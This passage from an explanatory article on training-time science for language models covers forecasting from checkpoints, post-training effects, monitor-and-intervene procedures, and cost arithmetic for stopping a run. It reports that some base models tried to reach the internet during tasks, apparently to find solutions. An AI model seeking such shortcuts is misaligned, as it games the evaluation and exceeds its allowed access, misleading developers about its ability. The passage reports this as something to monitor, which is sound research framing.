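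These results can't show whether the agent records or the longer texts caused the improvement, because both were added in stage 3. They also come from a single run. Qin and colleagues didn't try to forecast later scores from earlier ones, but an extrapolation from stage 2 would have missed the jump.

Post-training changes the results again. The base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 solved 34% and 38% of the tasks, while their post-trained versions solved 49% and 74%. The gap between the two models grew from 3.5 points to almost 25. MiMo's base version submitted no change in 35% of attempts, compared with 2% after post-training. The base and post-trained models used different scaffolds, so the sizes of these gains are approximate. When Qin and colleagues gave four base models the same brief finetuning, the models kept their order, but with four models this would happen by chance one time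 in 24.

Developers can also find unwanted behavior in the logs. In 144 of 24,000 attempts, six finished base models tried to access the internet, and in 17 of those they seemed to be looking for the solution. A developer could make the same count at every checkpoint to record what the model does when a shortcut is available, which a score alone doesn't show.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

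Biderman and colleagues measure progress towards a science of training by three abilities, each of which builds on the one before. The first is to forecast a property of a model before its run ends, ideally before it begins. The second is to notice during training that a run is heading towards an undesirable result and redirect it. The third is to choose the desired properties in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces them. They add that even achieving all three wouldn't prove understanding, because someone could fit a curve to past runs or try recipes until one worked.

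Barez and colleagues break the second ability into four steps:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at each checkpoint.
2. Set its acceptable range, and the response if it leaves that range, before training.
3. If it does, change the data or the training method, or go back to an earlier checkpoint and resume from there.
4. Test again, and keep checking that the behavior doesn't return.

No published system does all of this at scale. OpenAI's monitoring covers much of the first two steps for reinforcement learning, and Howe's monitoring recipe covers them for copying in small models. The closest complete example comes from finetuning, where researchers can track a trait with persona vectors and steer the model away from it during training.

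The fourth step matters because changes to the data can have side effects. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some people's personal information led the model to memorize more of what remained. Adding one person's information made the model about 7.5 times as likely to memorize other people's.

There are early examples of the third ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological hazards from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models didn't learn the targeted knowledge, and finetuning them to restore it was hard. Hitting a numerical target is harder. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should depict women in each profession at the rates found in labor statistics. Matching those rates in the training data isn't enough, and no current training method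 achieves this.

### When to stop a half-finished run

A forecast is useful to a developer if it can change a decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that a training run costs $20 million and is half finished, and the developer fears that the final model will have a dangerous behavior. Stopping means paying $20 million for a new run with different data. Continuing costs another $10 million. If the behavior then appears, the developer loses a further $100 million ($20 million for a new run and $80 million from harm and delay).

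Let p be the probability that the behavior appears, C the cost of a full run, f the share already completed and V the additional cost if the behavior appears. Assuming that a new run would be free of the behavior, stopping is cheaper when

C < (1 − f) · C + p · V, or p > f · C / V.

Here the threshold is 0.5 × 20/100, or 10%. If the developer would catch the behavior before it did any harm, V would be only the $20 million for a new run, and the threshold would be 50%. The threshold also rises as the run progresses, because the developer would have more work to repeat.

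The threshold depends on how likely the new run is to develop the same behavior. If that chance were 10%, and a third run would certainly work, the threshold would rise from 10% to 18%. A cheap repair would raise it more. If $1 million of post-training removed the behavior four times out of five, before it did any harm, V would fall to $21 million and the threshold would be 48%. This is one reason developers often prefer to fix problems after pretraining, though the calculation assumes they can tell whether the repair worked.

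Changing the data and continuing from the current checkpoint can be worthwhile at a much lower probability. If this costs $1 million and halves the chance of the behavior, it saves $50 million times p on average, so it is better than continuing unchanged when p is above 2%. A forecast too uncertain to justify abandoning a run could still justify changing the data.

### What the absence of a warning is worth

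Barez and colleagues warn that testing intermediate checkpoints offers limited assurance about the final model, because an ability can appear after a little more training. Such a test may therefore have low recall.

Suppose the dangerous behavior appears in 20 of every 100 comparable runs, and a test at the halfway point has a recall of 0.5 and gives false alarms in 5% of the other runs. The test flags 10 of the 20 bad runs and 4 of the other 80. Of the 86 runs it doesn't flag, 10 are bad, so the risk for a run without a warning is 11.6%, which is still above the 10% threshold for stopping.

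| Recall | Risk after a warning | Risk without a warning | Cheaper choice without a warning | Average saving from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 11.6% | Stop | $0 |
| 0.7 | 78% | 7.3% | Continue | $2.2 million |
| 0.9 | 82% | 2.6% | Continue | $5.8 million |

With a recall of 0.5, the developer should stop whatever the result, so the test doesn't help with the decision. Raising recall to 0.9 hardly changes how likely the behavior is after a warning, but it makes the absence of a warning much stronger evidence that the behavior won't appear.

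If only 5 in 100 runs were bad, the developer would continue by default. A warning from the test with a recall of 0.5 would raise the risk of a bad run to 34% and justify stopping, so the test would save about $1.8 million on average. Without a warning, the risk would fall to 2.7% and the developer would still continue.

The first checkpoint of the largest Pythia model had a recall of about 0.5 for memorized texts. For dangerous abilities and dispositions, nobody has measured the recall of tests on pretraining checkpoints, so a developer can't work out how much to lower the estimated risk when a test gives no warning.
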